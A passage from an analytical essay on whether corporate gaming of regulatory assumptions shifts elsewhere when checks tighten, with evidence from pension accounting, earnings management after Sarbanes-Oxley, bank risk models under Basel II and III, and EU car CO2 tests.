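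The letter had a large effect. The mean discount rate fell from 8.41% to 7.45% in a single year. Falling bond yields cannot easily explain the whole drop, because yields on high-quality bonds had also fallen by about a percentage point in 1991, and companies had then lowered their discount rates by only 0.15 points. The letter did not cover the separate rates that companies used to decide how much money to put into their pension funds. A survey by the consulting firm Buck found that these funding rates stayed at an average of 8.2% while the accounting rates fell from 8.2% to 7.3%. The law allowed companies to take a longer view when they set funding rates, so the difference alone is not a sign of gaming.

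Godwin then found that companies had offset the cut in discount rates by assuming slower pay growth. Mean assumed pay growth fell from 5.55% to 4.93%, far more than in earlier years. In a regression on 373 companies, each percentage-point cut in the discount rate was associated with a 0.46-point cut in assumed pay growth, after controlling for factors including the company's size, its previous pay assumption and the weight of pensions in its income. Of the 373 companies, 133 did not change their pay growth assumption.

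### Offset or lower inflation?

These results could have an innocent explanation, because the discount rate and assumed pay growth both include a forecast of inflation, and a company that expected lower inflation would honestly reduce both. To address this, Godwin compared 1993 with the previous five years in a random subset of 277 companies. In the earlier years, a one-point cut in the discount rate was associated with a 0.19-point cut in assumed pay growth. In 1993 it was associated with a 0.50-point cut, and the difference was highly statistically significant.

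These figures give a rough displacement rate. If a one-point change in assumed pay growth matters as much as a one-point change in the discount rate, as Brown's figures suggest, companies offset about two-thirds of the discount rate cut by lowering their pay growth assumptions. This estimate counts the whole fall in assumed pay growth as gaming. Counting only the excess over earlier years lowers it to about 31%. Both figures would be lower if pay growth matters somewhat less than the discount rate, as it does in Godwin's example of the 45-year-old.

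Even the 31% may include honest revisions. Companies had changed their discount rates very little before 1993, so they had little reason to revisit pay growth. A company forced to lower its discount rate by a full point would probably review all its assumptions, and might find that its pay growth forecast was also out of date. Companies with the highest pay growth assumptions in 1992 made the largest cuts, which fits this explanation, although those companies also had the most room to game.

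Godwin expected the offset to be greater in companies with a stronger incentive to report smooth earnings, but his two measures of that incentive were only weakly related to the cuts in assumed pay growth. He also lacked a comparison group unaffected by the letter. He had dropped 151 companies because their discount rates were already below 8%, and many of these needed to change little or nothing. If they cut assumed pay growth as much as the others did, lower inflation would be the better explanation.

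The strongest evidence for a deliberate offset comes from the actuaries who helped choose the assumptions. At a professional meeting in 1994, Abelanet said that when the discount rate fell by one percentage point, some employers limited the damage by cutting assumed pay growth by most of that amount. She named lower inflation as the most direct link between the two, but guessed that if discount rates rose again in 1994, assumed pay growth would not recover as much as it had fallen. Inflation should move the assumption in both directions, while an employer that is gaming it has reason only to lower it. McDaniel said one of her clients had considered tying assumed pay growth to the discount rate, but decided against it because it did not want to raise the assumption when the discount rate went up.

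Shelton reported considerable pressure from clients to lower the assumed rate of pay growth. She usually resisted, and lowered it for one client only after the client persuaded her that its long-term expectations really were lower. These anecdotes come from a few consultants and are weak evidence of how common such behaviour was, but they confirm that some employers knew which assumption the SEC was watching and which other one they could benefit from changing.

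Abelanet noticed that large companies barely changed their expected returns between 1992 and 1993, even though their discount rates fell sharply. She thought this was because lowering both would have raised pension costs enormously. If lower yields meant that the funds would earn less, leaving the expected return alone made it more optimistic. Counting only the assumptions that companies changed after the letter would miss this.

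Abelanet also described a paper from inside Mercer, a consulting firm, about how to respond to a proposed law that would narrow the permitted range of interest rates for some pension calculations. A plan might report roughly the same liability with a rate of 8.5% and retirement at 62 as with 7.25% and retirement at 65. The paper raised the question of whether an actuary could properly choose the later retirement age to soften the effect of the law. Gaming would then shift from the interest rate to the assumption about when people retire. The paper predates any such law, so it is evidence that advisers considered this shift, not that it happened.

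Even after the SEC's letter, companies could still game the discount rate to some extent. To justify a rate, Mercer used a computer program that built many portfolios from acceptable bonds and picked the one with the highest implied rate. For one listed utility, the program produced a rate of 8%, when the actuaries had expected 7.25%. The utility thought 8% too aggressive and used 7.5%. McDaniel's clients also feared standing out from other companies, which limited their gaming even where the rule left room for it.

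### Changing the investments to fit the assumption

Chuk (2013), in *Economic Consequences of Mandated Accounting Disclosures*, studied how companies responded when a revised standard, SFAS 132R, required them to disclose how they had divided their pension funds between types of asset. Readers could now compare a company's expected return with the investments that were supposed to produce it. Companies with inflated expected returns lowered them, moved money into riskier assets that might earn those returns, or did both.

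The second response makes the assumption more accurate but exposes the pension fund to larger losses. Because it changes the fund's actual investments, an auditor examining the assumption afterwards would find nothing wrong with it. Recovering share prices may explain part of the move into shares, since they would have raised the proportion of shares in many funds when the rule came in 2003 anyway.

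Anantharaman and colleagues studied the same connection in reverse. Since 1985, American accounting rules had allowed companies to count the expected return in operating income, a profit figure that investors watch closely. A riskier portfolio justified a higher expected return, which raised reported profit, while the accounts smoothed out swings in the portfolio's value. From 2017, a new standard, ASU 2017-07, moved the expected return out of operating income. The expected return itself and net income did not change, and companies had already disclosed the details in footnotes.

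Affected US companies then reduced the share of risky assets in their pension funds by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, compared with Canadian companies that the rule did not cover. The reduction was larger where pensions mattered more to the company's accounts and where analysts forecast operating income. The US also cut its corporate tax rate at the end of 2017, which could have affected pension investments there but not in Canada, but a tax cut would not obviously produce this pattern across companies. The standard made a high expected return less rewarding without adding any check on it, and companies reduced the real risk they had taken to support it.

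### Revenue and costs in Ecuador

Tax returns offer a larger test, although the shift is between reported items rather than modelling assumptions. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied Ecuadorian companies that had declared less revenue than other records implied. The tax authority told the companies about the discrepancies and let them correct their returns. Those that responded raised their reported revenue, and matched the authority's figure when the notice stated it. They also raised reported costs by 96 cents for every added dollar of revenue.

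Companies pay tax on profit, so the extra costs cancelled almost all of the gain in tax. At a tax rate of 25%, a dollar of added revenue should bring in 25 cents of tax, but with 96 cents of new costs it brings in one cent. The displacement rate is 96% by the measure used for the nuclear operators.

The near-complete offset needs explaining, because a false dollar of costs saves the same amount of tax whatever the company's revenue. The insured operator's reward was just as steady, yet it did not shift at all. A tax inspector may look at the ratio of costs to revenue, in which case declaring higher revenue would make higher costs look normal and let the company claim more without arousing suspicion.

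The added costs could also be genuine. A business that hides sales may also hide the related purchases to keep its profit margin looking ordinary. Once it has to declare the sales, it has good reason to declare the purchases. A company with a true profit margin of 4% would have 96 cents of costs for each dollar of revenue. To tell genuine costs from invented ones, the authority would need records of purchases as good as its records of sales. Inventing costs would also be falsification, which goes beyond gaming assumptions. The 96-cent figure covers only companies that amended their returns, not those that ignored the notice.

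### From estimates to business decisions

Accounting researchers distinguish two ways that companies manage their reported earnings. In accrual-based earnings management, a company adjusts its estimates, for instance by setting aside too much for bad debts in a good year and releasing the excess in a poor one. In real earnings management, it changes its operations, for instance by postponing research or advertising until the next financial year. Auditors can dispute an estimate, but they have little standing to tell a company how much to advertise.

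The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 to tighten control over company accounts after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that accrual-based earnings management rose steadily from 1987 until the law passed and then fell, while real earnings management declined before the law and increased after it. Like the licence applicant, companies that only just reached an important earnings target had a fixed result to meet, and they relied less on estimates and more on real decisions than similar companies had before the law.

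However, the law applied to nearly all listed companies at about the same time, so researchers mainly have to compare the periods before and after it. The scandals, the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen and the end of the technology boom fell in the same few years, and each could have changed how companies reported and what they spent. Real earnings management is also hard to measure. Researchers usually infer it from spending or production that looks unusual for the industry, but a company may cut advertising because it has found a cheaper way to reach customers. Cohen later re-examined such measures with Pandit, Wasley and Zach in *Measuring Real Activity Management* (2020), and they found that the standard versions can indicate manipulation too often and that comparing companies with similar profitability reduces the problem. This weakens the evidence for a shift after 2002 but does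 not show that none took place.

Comment letters allow a better comparison. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the SEC to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, and the SEC writes to a company when a filing appears deficient or unclear. Cunningham and colleagues found that after receiving a letter, companies managed their earnings less through estimates and more through real decisions, such as cutting research or advertising. They summarised the research in *An Examination of Changes in Earnings Management after Receiving SEC Comment Letters* (2016), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Because letters reach different companies in different years, a single national event such as the Enron scandal cannot easily explain the change. But the SEC does not send letters at random. A company with a questionable filing may already be in difficulty,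 and it may make such cuts because it is short of money.

A study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) offers another explanation for cuts in research spending. It compared companies that came under closer SEC oversight after a reorganisation in 2007 with others that did not. The first group spent less on research and development, innovated less and had less volatile share prices. The study attributes the lower research spending to caution, although the usual measures would count it as real earnings management. When managers can no longer use accounting discretion to cushion a bad result, they avoid projects that might produce one. Risk-taking fell more where managers had more reason to worry about their careers, and where earnings management had fallen more.

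Tighter oversight does real harm under both readings, but it displaces gaming in only one. A manager who postpones research to reach this year's earnings target is still gaming the result by other means, while one who drops a risky project for fear of having to report an honest loss has become too cautious rather than gaming. Lower research spending fits either reading, so a researcher needs more evidence to tell them apart, such as whether the spending returns once the company has met its target.

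*Information versus Investment* (Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina, 2022) models managers who can misreport earnings, distort real investment or do both. In the model, if regulation eliminated misreporting altogether, managers would distort investment more, earnings would become less informative and companies would pay more for capital. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and Accounting Manipulation*, by Zakolyukina, puts the resulting fall in average company value at 5.7%, with more modest effects on society as a whole. These results are simulated and depend on how well the model captures managers' incentives. The model still implies that the best level of disclosure regulation is stricter than the estimated US level, even after accounting for the additional investment distortion.

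## Did banks shift their gaming after the Basel reforms?

Researchers have found strong evidence that banks biased their risk models to understate how much capital they need, but much less evidence that a reform led them to move the bias from one assumption to another. Banking should be a good place to look for such shifts, because supervisors have tried to stop this understatement for almost forty years, mainly through three international agreements, Basel I, II and III. Each later agreement was partly a response to the way banks had exploited the one before.

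### How a loan turns into a capital requirement

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. Banks generally prefer to fund themselves with cheaper borrowed money, so supervisors set a minimum:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

A loan of €100 with a risk weight of 100% requires €8 of capital, and one with a risk weight of 50% requires €4.

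Under Basel I, agreed in 1988, supervisors set the risk weights themselves. Almost every loan to a company was weighted at 100%, so lending €100 to a solid manufacturer required the same €8 of capital as lending it to a struggling one, although the struggling one paid more interest. In a review for the Basel Committee, which writes these agreements, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues wrote that banks could weaken the rules by moving to riskier assets within the same weighting band or by capital arbitrage, which means restructuring a transaction to require less capital for much the same risk.

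Jones (2000), in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord*, described how American banks did the latter. Suppose a bank has $100 of credit card loans and is confident that losses will not exceed $4. Keeping the loans requires $8 of capital. The bank could sell them to a separate company, promise to cover the first $4 of losses, and still bear nearly all the risk. American regulators anticipated this and required a dollar of capital for every dollar promised, or $4. But if the separate company made the loans from the start, the rules treated the bank's promise as an ordinary $4 loan and required 8% of that, or 32 cents.

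This looks like a shift from one legal form to another, though Jones described the techniques without measuring how much business moved because of the stricter rule. Before the 2007 crisis, banks financed $1.3 trillion of assets through off-balance-sheet vehicles, according to *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013). The banks guaranteed the assets in a form that required them to hold little capital, and banks with less capital did this more. When investors fled, most of the losses fell on the banks.

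### The numbers a bank supplies

Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let large banks calculate risk weights with internal models, meaning their own risk models, approved by their supervisor. The main inputs for each loan are:

- the probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower defaults within a year
- the loss given default (LGD), the share of the loan the bank would then lose
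- the exposure at default (EAD), the amount the borrower would owe at that point

Under the foundation approach, a bank estimates only the probability of default (PD), and the supervisor supplies standard values for loss given default and exposure at default. Under the advanced approach, the bank estimates all three, as well as the loan's effective maturity.

For a loan to a large company, the Basel II formula is:

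capital = 1.06 × EAD × LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × maturity factor

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. The first term in the square brackets is the share of similar borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. Subtracting the PD leaves the unexpected share. With a PD of 0.38%, about 8.3% of borrowers default in such a year. At the standard LGD of 45% and a maturity of two and a half years, the bank needs €5.19 of capital for a €100 loan.

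If defaults were independent, R would be zero, the two terms in the brackets would cancel out and the bank would need no capital. The same assumption made two valves look fifty times safer than they were, but the supervisor sets R, so the bank cannot game it. Banks had more freedom with their trading portfolios, where they used their own assumptions about how asset prices move together in their internal models.

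Of the remaining inputs, a bank has more reason to understate LGD than PD, because the same percentage cut saves more capital and LGD is harder to check. Capital is proportional to LGD, so lowering LGD by a fifth lowers the requirement by a fifth. In the example, the bank would have to lower PD by about 35%, to roughly 0.25%, to save as much. A supervisor can count defaults after a year, but a bank may need many years to recover what it can from a bankrupt borrower.

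### One borrower, two estimates

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested whether banks understated borrowers' probability of default (PD). It used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, which covered 1,603 banks. Only 45 banks, mostly the largest, chose internal models. Supervisors approved these models one loan portfolio at a time and delayed approval when a model was unsatisfactory or based on too little data. For several years, each of the 45 banks therefore had some loans under approved models and others still under fixed risk weights. The banks estimated PDs for both groups, but the estimates affected required capital only for loans under approved models.

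| Loans from the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Under approved models | Still under fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average PD the banks reported | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share of loans that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average risk weight, using the banks' own PDs | 49% | 59% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

When a low estimated probability of default (PD) reduced the capital they had to hold, banks underestimated default rates every year, by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points and about 0.8 on average. The same banks were accurate or slightly pessimistic when a low estimate saved no capital. This difference is hard to attribute to the recession that began in 2008, which could have made models built on earlier data too optimistic but should have affected both groups.

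The two groups might still have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from two of the banks, only one of which had already moved its loan to an approved model. Both banks were estimating the probability that the same company would default within a year (the PD). The PD was 22% to 29% lower when it affected the bank's capital. Correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital requirement for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

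Banks also charged the same company 0.5 to 2 percentage points more interest when the loan was under an approved model. This suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they had reported. The strictest comparison covers only 1,677 observations, and Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from repayment patterns and company accounts. Supervisors could not have made this comparison because they did not see the interest rates on loan contracts.

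### Which banks and loans had the lowest estimates?

Reported probabilities of default (PDs) fell furthest below actual default rates for the safest borrowers, where the capital formula is steepest and a small reduction in PD saves the most capital. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under approved models into four equal groups by reported PD and recalculated required capital with actual default rates.

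| Reported PD | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per €100 unsecured, as reported | Capital per €100 at actual default rates | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 | €24.4 billion |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 | €5.7 billion |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 | €3.4 billion |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 | €1.2 billion |

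The shortfall totals €34.7 billion, or 76% of the capital that the banks were required to hold against these loans. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because sorting loans by reported PD puts many honest underestimates in the lowest group, which exaggerates the gap there. Sorting also puts many honest overestimates in the highest group, so honest error alone would make actual defaults in that group fall below the reported PDs, but they were 20% above.

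Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default (PDs) for the same company in the same year. PDs were about 2% higher for each extra percentage point in a bank's capital ratio. Banks that depended more on lending for their income also reported lower PDs. These patterns are hard to attribute to poor modelling, because a bank's need for capital has no bearing on whether its borrower will default.

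Banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) for existing loans did not change significantly when a portfolio moved to an approved model. Underestimation was worse in new loans. In 2009, PDs for loans made in the year after the reform underestimated actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more than PDs for loans made in the year before. By 2010, the difference was about one point. Loans under fixed risk weights showed no significant difference. A sudden cut in existing borrowers' PDs would have attracted supervisors' attention, whereas a new borrower has no earlier estimate from the same bank to compare with.

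Banks could not change an approved model without permission, so they may have done some of the shading through its inputs. These can include judgements about a company's management or competitive position, which a loan officer can make more or less generously. Behn and colleagues suggest this mechanism but do not observe it. They also consider the more innocent explanation that a bank wins new business mainly from borrowers whom its model happens to rate too highly. That would account for low estimated default probabilities on new loans, but a bank that believed a borrower was safe would have little reason to charge it more interest.

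### A new reward for low estimates

Behn and colleagues found good evidence of gaming, but it may not have shifted from elsewhere. Before Basel II, a bank's estimate of a company's probability of default (PD) did not affect how much capital the bank had to hold, so the bank gained nothing by understating it to the supervisor. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the reform raised the reward for that task from zero, which is enough to explain more understatement whether or not banks had reduced some other kind of gaming.

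Basel II made one old technique less useful because a risky company no longer had the same risk weight as a safe one. If that pushed banks into shading their PDs, the banks that had relied most on such techniques under Basel I should have shaded their PDs most under Basel II. Behn and colleagues did not measure what each bank had done under Basel I, so their results cannot show whether banks replaced one technique with the other. They did find that the 45 banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept fixed weights, so the capital the 45 banks saved supported additional loans.

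### Shifting from default to loss estimates

Banks using the advanced approach could understate loss given default (LGD) as well as the probability of default (PD), so comparing them with banks that could understate only PD helps show whether banks substitute one for the other. If they do, banks using the advanced approach should have understated PD less.

Behn and colleagues compared about 132,000 loans under the advanced approach with 101,000 under the foundation approach. In 2008, estimated probabilities of default (PDs) fell further short of actual defaults under the advanced approach. The shortfalls were similar in 2009, and from 2010 to 2012 they were larger under the foundation approach. Yet risk weights tended to be lower and losses higher under the advanced approach. They suggest that banks able to understate either PD or loss given default (LGD) may have preferred to understate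 LGD, where supervisors would find it harder to detect, but they had too little data to establish this statistically. Banks also chose which approach to use, so those that wanted more room to game may have picked the advanced one.

Larger banks reported somewhat higher PDs for the same company, which is consistent with the same idea. Behn and colleagues note that these banks had other ways to reduce their capital requirements, including LGD and the rules on trading risk. But the higher PDs may simply reflect better models or closer supervision at larger banks.

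A Basel Committee study found that banks' PDs were on average reasonably consistent with actual defaults, according to Banking Day's *BIS at a loss as PDs, LGDs and LVRs diverge*. The match was closest for credit cards and weakest for small business loans. This is evidence that internal models are informative for at least some kinds of lending, although an average across many kinds can conceal the underestimates that Behn and colleagues found in German corporate loans.

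The same study did not find a similar match between LGDs and actual losses. Banks could have caused this mismatch by shifting their gaming to LGD, which supervisors find harder to check. It could also reflect honest error, because whatever makes LGD harder to check also makes it harder to estimate. The mismatch alone does not show that the estimates were too low.

### When trading risk rises, loan estimates fall

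Abbassi and Schmidt (2018), in *A comprehensive view on risk reporting*, asked whether pressure on one part of a bank's capital requirement affects its estimates in another. They compared the probabilities of default (PDs) that different German banks gave the same company in the same quarter, using data on 38 banks and 17,339 borrowers from 2008 to 2012. Banks with more trading risk reported lower PDs, even though a bank's trading portfolio has no bearing on whether a borrower will default.

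Banks with trading risk one standard deviation higher reported default probabilities 0.03 percentage points lower. Abbassi and Schmidt convert this into a 3.6 percentage point reduction in the risk weight using the average slope of the capital formula, which is very steep for the safest borrowers. Their direct estimate of the effect on risk weights is much smaller, about 0.7 points. The estimate rises to 4.9 points for the quarter of observations where banks had the least capital, and there was no statistically significant effect where banks had the most capital.

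The banks recovered roughly a quarter of the extra requirement, if the effect on these borrowers holds for all the banks' lending. One standard deviation of trading risk adds about 2.1% of a bank's total assets to its risk-weighted assets, the total on which required capital depends. Loans make up about 69% of assets, so cutting their risk weights by 0.7 points takes about 0.5% of total assets back off. The same calculation gives a recovery of about 160% for banks with the least capital. That is too large to take literally, so the effect on these company loans probably does not extend to all of those banks' lending.

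This is close to the mechanism behind displacement in the nuclear example, where an operator that needs a certain total makes up for what it loses in one class of assumptions by shading another more. The effect was also one-sided, since banks reported lower PDs when trading risk rose but did not significantly raise them when it fell. Some employers were similarly expected to be slow to reverse their cuts in assumed pay growth. However, the banks were responding to higher trading risk, not to a new check that stopped them from gaming their trading models, so this was not a case of gaming moving from one model to another.

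Abbassi and Schmidt regard the behaviour as a use of permitted discretion, not as abuse. They found it only at banks using the advanced approach. This fits poorly with a simple theory of substitution, which predicts that a bank able to adjust only its PDs would adjust them more. They suggest that banks wanting more discretion chose the advanced approach.

After 2012, European supervision became stricter, with higher capital requirements, a large review of banks' assets and a new common supervisor for the euro area. In the years to 2016, the link between trading risk and probabilities of default (PDs) disappeared for banks on average but persisted at those with the least capital. Stricter supervision may have reduced the discretion that most banks used, or the end of the financial crisis may have reduced their need for it. That the link persisted at the banks with the least capital also fits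 the licence applicant's case.

### New models for each stress test

European stress tests come closer to a before-and-after comparison. Supervisors set a severe recession scenario, and each bank projects its losses over three years. Banks must assume that their balance sheet stays as it was on a date before the scenario was published. They use their own models to project how their loans would perform, though supervisors challenge the results. In the United States, the Federal Reserve uses its own models for the results it publishes.

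Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, compared the tests of 2014 and 2016. Projected losses can change because the scenario, the bank's loans or its model has changed. Banks do not publish their models, but the European Banking Authority publishes the loss rates that the models produce for each bank and country. Niepmann and Stebunovs used these to estimate an approximate version of each bank's model:

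log(l / (1 − l)) = α + β × F

Here l is the projected loss rate on a type of loan, such as corporate loans. F combines a country's economic growth, unemployment and inflation into one measure of economic conditions, α is the bank's usual level of losses, and β is its sensitivity to those conditions. Having separate estimates for 2014 and 2016 makes it possible to apply the 2014 model to the 2016 scenario and loans. The difference between that projection and the 2016 model's projection is the effect of the change in models.

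By one estimate, total projected losses in 2016 would have been about 28% higher if the banks had kept their 2014 models. At the ten banks that benefited most, the change in models reduced projected losses by an average of 15% of their core capital. The largest reductions came at banks where the new scenario would otherwise have raised projected losses most. These banks also relied more on internal models for their capital requirements.

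Better models could also produce lower losses, but they would not be expected to do so mainly for the banks that the new scenario hurt. Niepmann and Stebunovs, in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, an earlier draft of the full study with somewhat different estimates, also applied each year's models to the other year's test:

| Total projected losses in the severe scenario | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
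|---|---|---|
| 2014 models | €254 billion | €237 billion |
| 2016 models | €387 billion | €179 billion |

The 2016 models projected lower losses than the 2014 models on the 2016 test but much higher losses on the 2014 test, so they were not more lenient in general. One would expect this pattern if banks fitted their models to each test's scenario.

Errors in the estimated models could create part of this pattern. If an estimate exaggerates the losses a bank's 2014 model would have projected under the 2016 scenario, the bank will appear to have faced a large increase in losses and then changed its model to offset it. The draft partly addresses this by measuring the change in models on the 2014 scenario and loans, which that error does not affect, and the relationship remains. Across 50 banks, a 10% larger increase in losses from the new scenario and changes in loans went with a model change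 that reduced losses by about 8%.

Investors seem to have read the results in the same way. Share prices and the cost of insuring against default both rose more at banks whose model changes had reduced projected losses more. If investors had thought the loans had become safer, the insurance should have become cheaper. Niepmann and Stebunovs infer that investors expected supervisors to require less capital, which benefits shareholders and hurts the banks' creditors.

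An offset of 8% out of 10% is nearly as large as full displacement, but it is not displacement as defined here, because banks had never written the scenario and a harsher one therefore removed no gaming. The harsher scenario made the result worse, and banks recovered most of the difference through the part of the test they still controlled. A bank would be in a similar position if a check exposed shading in one of its assumptions, so the offset makes displacement more plausible but does not demonstrate it.

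### What closer supervision achieved

The same stress tests also offer evidence that scrutiny can reduce gaming. Niepmann and Stebunovs found that banks with little capital to spare tended to have more accurate models in 2016 than in 2014, while the models of stronger banks tended to get worse. They think supervisors had concentrated on the weaker banks. The banks that changed their models most in their own favour had relatively accurate models in 2014, so they may have faced fewer questions. If so, the banks that supervisors examined less gamed their models more, but this difference between banks doesn't show that gaming moved from one assumption to another within a model.

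*The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (Kok, Müller, Ongena and Pancaro, 2023) uses confidential records of the 2016 test. Banks that took part later reduced their credit risk compared with banks that did not. The reduction was greater at banks that supervisors had questioned more intensively, and it depended on the bank having a strong risk management culture. Higher capital requirements and the publication of results did not have the same effect.

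This could be negative displacement, but it is not yet evidence of more honest modelling, because a bank can lend more safely and still understate its risk estimates. Understating them would also lower any measure of credit risk that comes from the bank's own models.

The banking industry has disputed that gaming is common. *Uses and abuses of modelling adjustments*, a paper by the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a trade body for banks, found no link between changes to internal models and the pressures that might lead a bank to game them, such as a shortage of capital. AFME has an obvious interest in the answer, but the result is compatible with the German evidence. Behn and colleagues found the largest underestimates in new loans under models that supervisors had already approved, and a study of changes to models would miss gaming that required no change.

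### The limits in the final Basel III package

In 2017, the Basel Committee completed reforms that directly restrict banks' internal models. They raised the minimum probability of default for company loans from 0.03% to 0.05% and tightened the rules on how banks estimate their inputs. They also set an output floor, which limits how far internal models can reduce a bank's total capital requirement. That year, the European Central Bank began a review of banks' internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations.

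The higher minimum PD would have done little to correct the underestimates in Germany. In the safest quarter of loans, banks reported an average PD of 0.06%, already above the new minimum, while 0.53% of borrowers defaulted.

Another part of the package, which the European Union began applying in January 2025, could provide the missing test of displacement. For companies with annual revenue above €500 million, banks must now use the supervisor's LGD instead of their own estimate, but they still estimate the PD. Below that threshold, they can continue to estimate both. If banks shift their shading from LGD to PD, the PDs they report for companies just above the threshold should fall relative to those for companies just below it, without a matching fall in defaults.

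Neither Behn and colleagues nor Abbassi and Schmidt had a reform like this to study, in which supervisors stopped banks from using one of their own estimates for some borrowers but let them keep using another. Comparing companies on either side of the threshold would still need care, because the output floor reduces the reward for all shading at banks where it binds, and the European Central Bank's examinations may have made banks more cautious about their PDs at about the same time. Both would make displacement harder to detect, but they should affect the two groups of companies in much the same way.

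## Did carmakers shift their gaming when emissions tests changed?

Between 2017 and 2020, the European Union replaced the laboratory test behind every new car's official CO2 figure. Carmakers had used the old test to understate emissions, and the new one removed many of the ways they did this. If checks displace gaming, a reform this large should have displaced some of it. Carmakers did change their behaviour, but the best-documented change was a response to a separate rule that made high emissions figures profitable for a few years.

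### How a car gets its official CO2 figure

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the EU, a national authority must certify that the model meets the technical rules, a step called type approval. To measure CO2, technicians drive a test car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. The rollers must resist the wheels as much as the air and the tyres would on a road. To find the right resistance, the carmaker usually lets a car coast from 130 km/h on a test track and records how quickly it slows. After the laboratory test, the carmaker declares a CO2 value for the model.

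The official figure is therefore a model's prediction of emissions on the road, based on assumptions about the car's weight and resistance, the state of its battery at the start of the test, and how people drive. A low figure is normally worth a lot of money, because the EU sets each carmaker a target for the average CO2 of its new cars and charges €95 per car sold for every gram per kilometre (g/km) above it. A carmaker that sells a million cars and misses by 5 g/km owes €475 million, as the blogger LeRaffl (2026) calculates in *Good on Paper*.

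### What the new test closed

The Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) replaced the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which dates from the 1970s. Suarez, Komnos and colleagues (2023), of the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), compare the two tests in *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*.

| | NEDC | WLTP |
|---|---|---|
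| Test drive | 11 km | 23.25 km, with more changes of speed |
| Weight of the car | Lower than in real use, even with only a driver aboard | Includes optional equipment and a typical load |
| Resistance on the rollers | Measured in unusually favourable conditions | Measured for the versions that need the most and the least energy |
| Other versions of the same model | Could take the tested car's value if they emitted up to 4% more | Each gets its own value, calculated from its energy demand |
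| Declared value | Could be lower than the measured value | Must be at least the measured value, plus 1% if the carmaker ran only one test |

By 2017, cars emitted almost 40% more CO2 on the road than they did in the NEDC, the old official test. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024), a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compares official figures with drivers' own fuel records. Between 2009, when the EU adopted its first CO2 targets for cars, and 2022, official emissions fell by 19.5% (with newer figures converted to the NEDC scale), but emissions on the road fell by only 5.8%. Carmakers had made increasing use of the flexibility in the old test once a low figure became valuable.

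### When a high figure became profitable

The EU's target for 2020 was 95 g/km, measured with the NEDC. In 2017, the Commission proposed later targets that would require cuts of 15% by 2025 and 30% by 2030 from a WLTP starting point. Each new car sold in 2020 would have an official NEDC figure, which would count towards the 95 g/km target, and an official WLTP figure, which would help to set the later ones. A carmaker would therefore do best with a low NEDC figure and a high WLTP figure for the same car.

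In April 2018, the campaign group Transport & Environment warned in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that carmakers would use the double testing this way. Three months later it published the first evidence, a leaked Commission letter and a background paper. The JRC had examined 114 sets of test data and found that carmakers' declared WLTP values averaged 4.5% above the measured ones, according to BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*. For some models the gap reached 13%. Under the NEDC, declared values had typically been about 4% below measured ones.

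Declared values moved from 4% below the measured value to 4.5% above it, a change of 8.5 percentage points. The new rules banned declaring less than the measured value and required a 1% margin after a single test. Those two requirements account for about 5 of the points, while carmakers chose to add the other 3.5.

The Commission also had some evidence that carmakers had prepared cars to emit more in the WLTP test than in the NEDC test. According to Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal*, they had switched off the start-stop function, which cuts the engine when the car is stationary, changed the pattern of gear shifts, and started with depleted batteries, which the engine burns extra fuel to recharge. Disabling a fuel-saving device for only one of the tests is harder to defend than declaring a high value, which broke no rule and so counts as gaming.

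Regulators mainly checked for understated emissions because, for decades, carmakers had gained only from understating them. The WLTP set a lower limit on the value a carmaker could declare but no upper limit. During the changeover from the NEDC to the WLTP, random tests checked for NEDC values that were too low. An inspector used to seeing understated values would probably have taken a high WLTP value as a sign of caution.

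This does not fit the definition of displacement, even though the gaming moved to something nobody was checking. If the new test had kept every loophole in the old one, and the EU had still calculated future targets from the 2020 figures, carmakers would have had the same reason to inflate those figures. They did so because a high starting point was now rewarded, much as German banks began to understate default probabilities when Basel II made low estimates valuable. The assumptions were not new either, since carmakers had long used battery charge and test conditions to lower measured emissions and now had a reason to use them to raise the results.

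### The effect on a target for a 100 g/km car

A car that emits 100 g/km in a properly run WLTP test would have to emit 85 g/km by 2025 to achieve a real 15% cut.

| | Starting value | 2025 target | Real cut required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest test and declaration | 100 g/km | 85 g/km | 15% |
| Declared value 4.5% too high | 104.5 g/km | 88.8 g/km | 11.2% |
| Test car also set up to emit 5% more | 109.7 g/km | 93.3 g/km | 6.7% |

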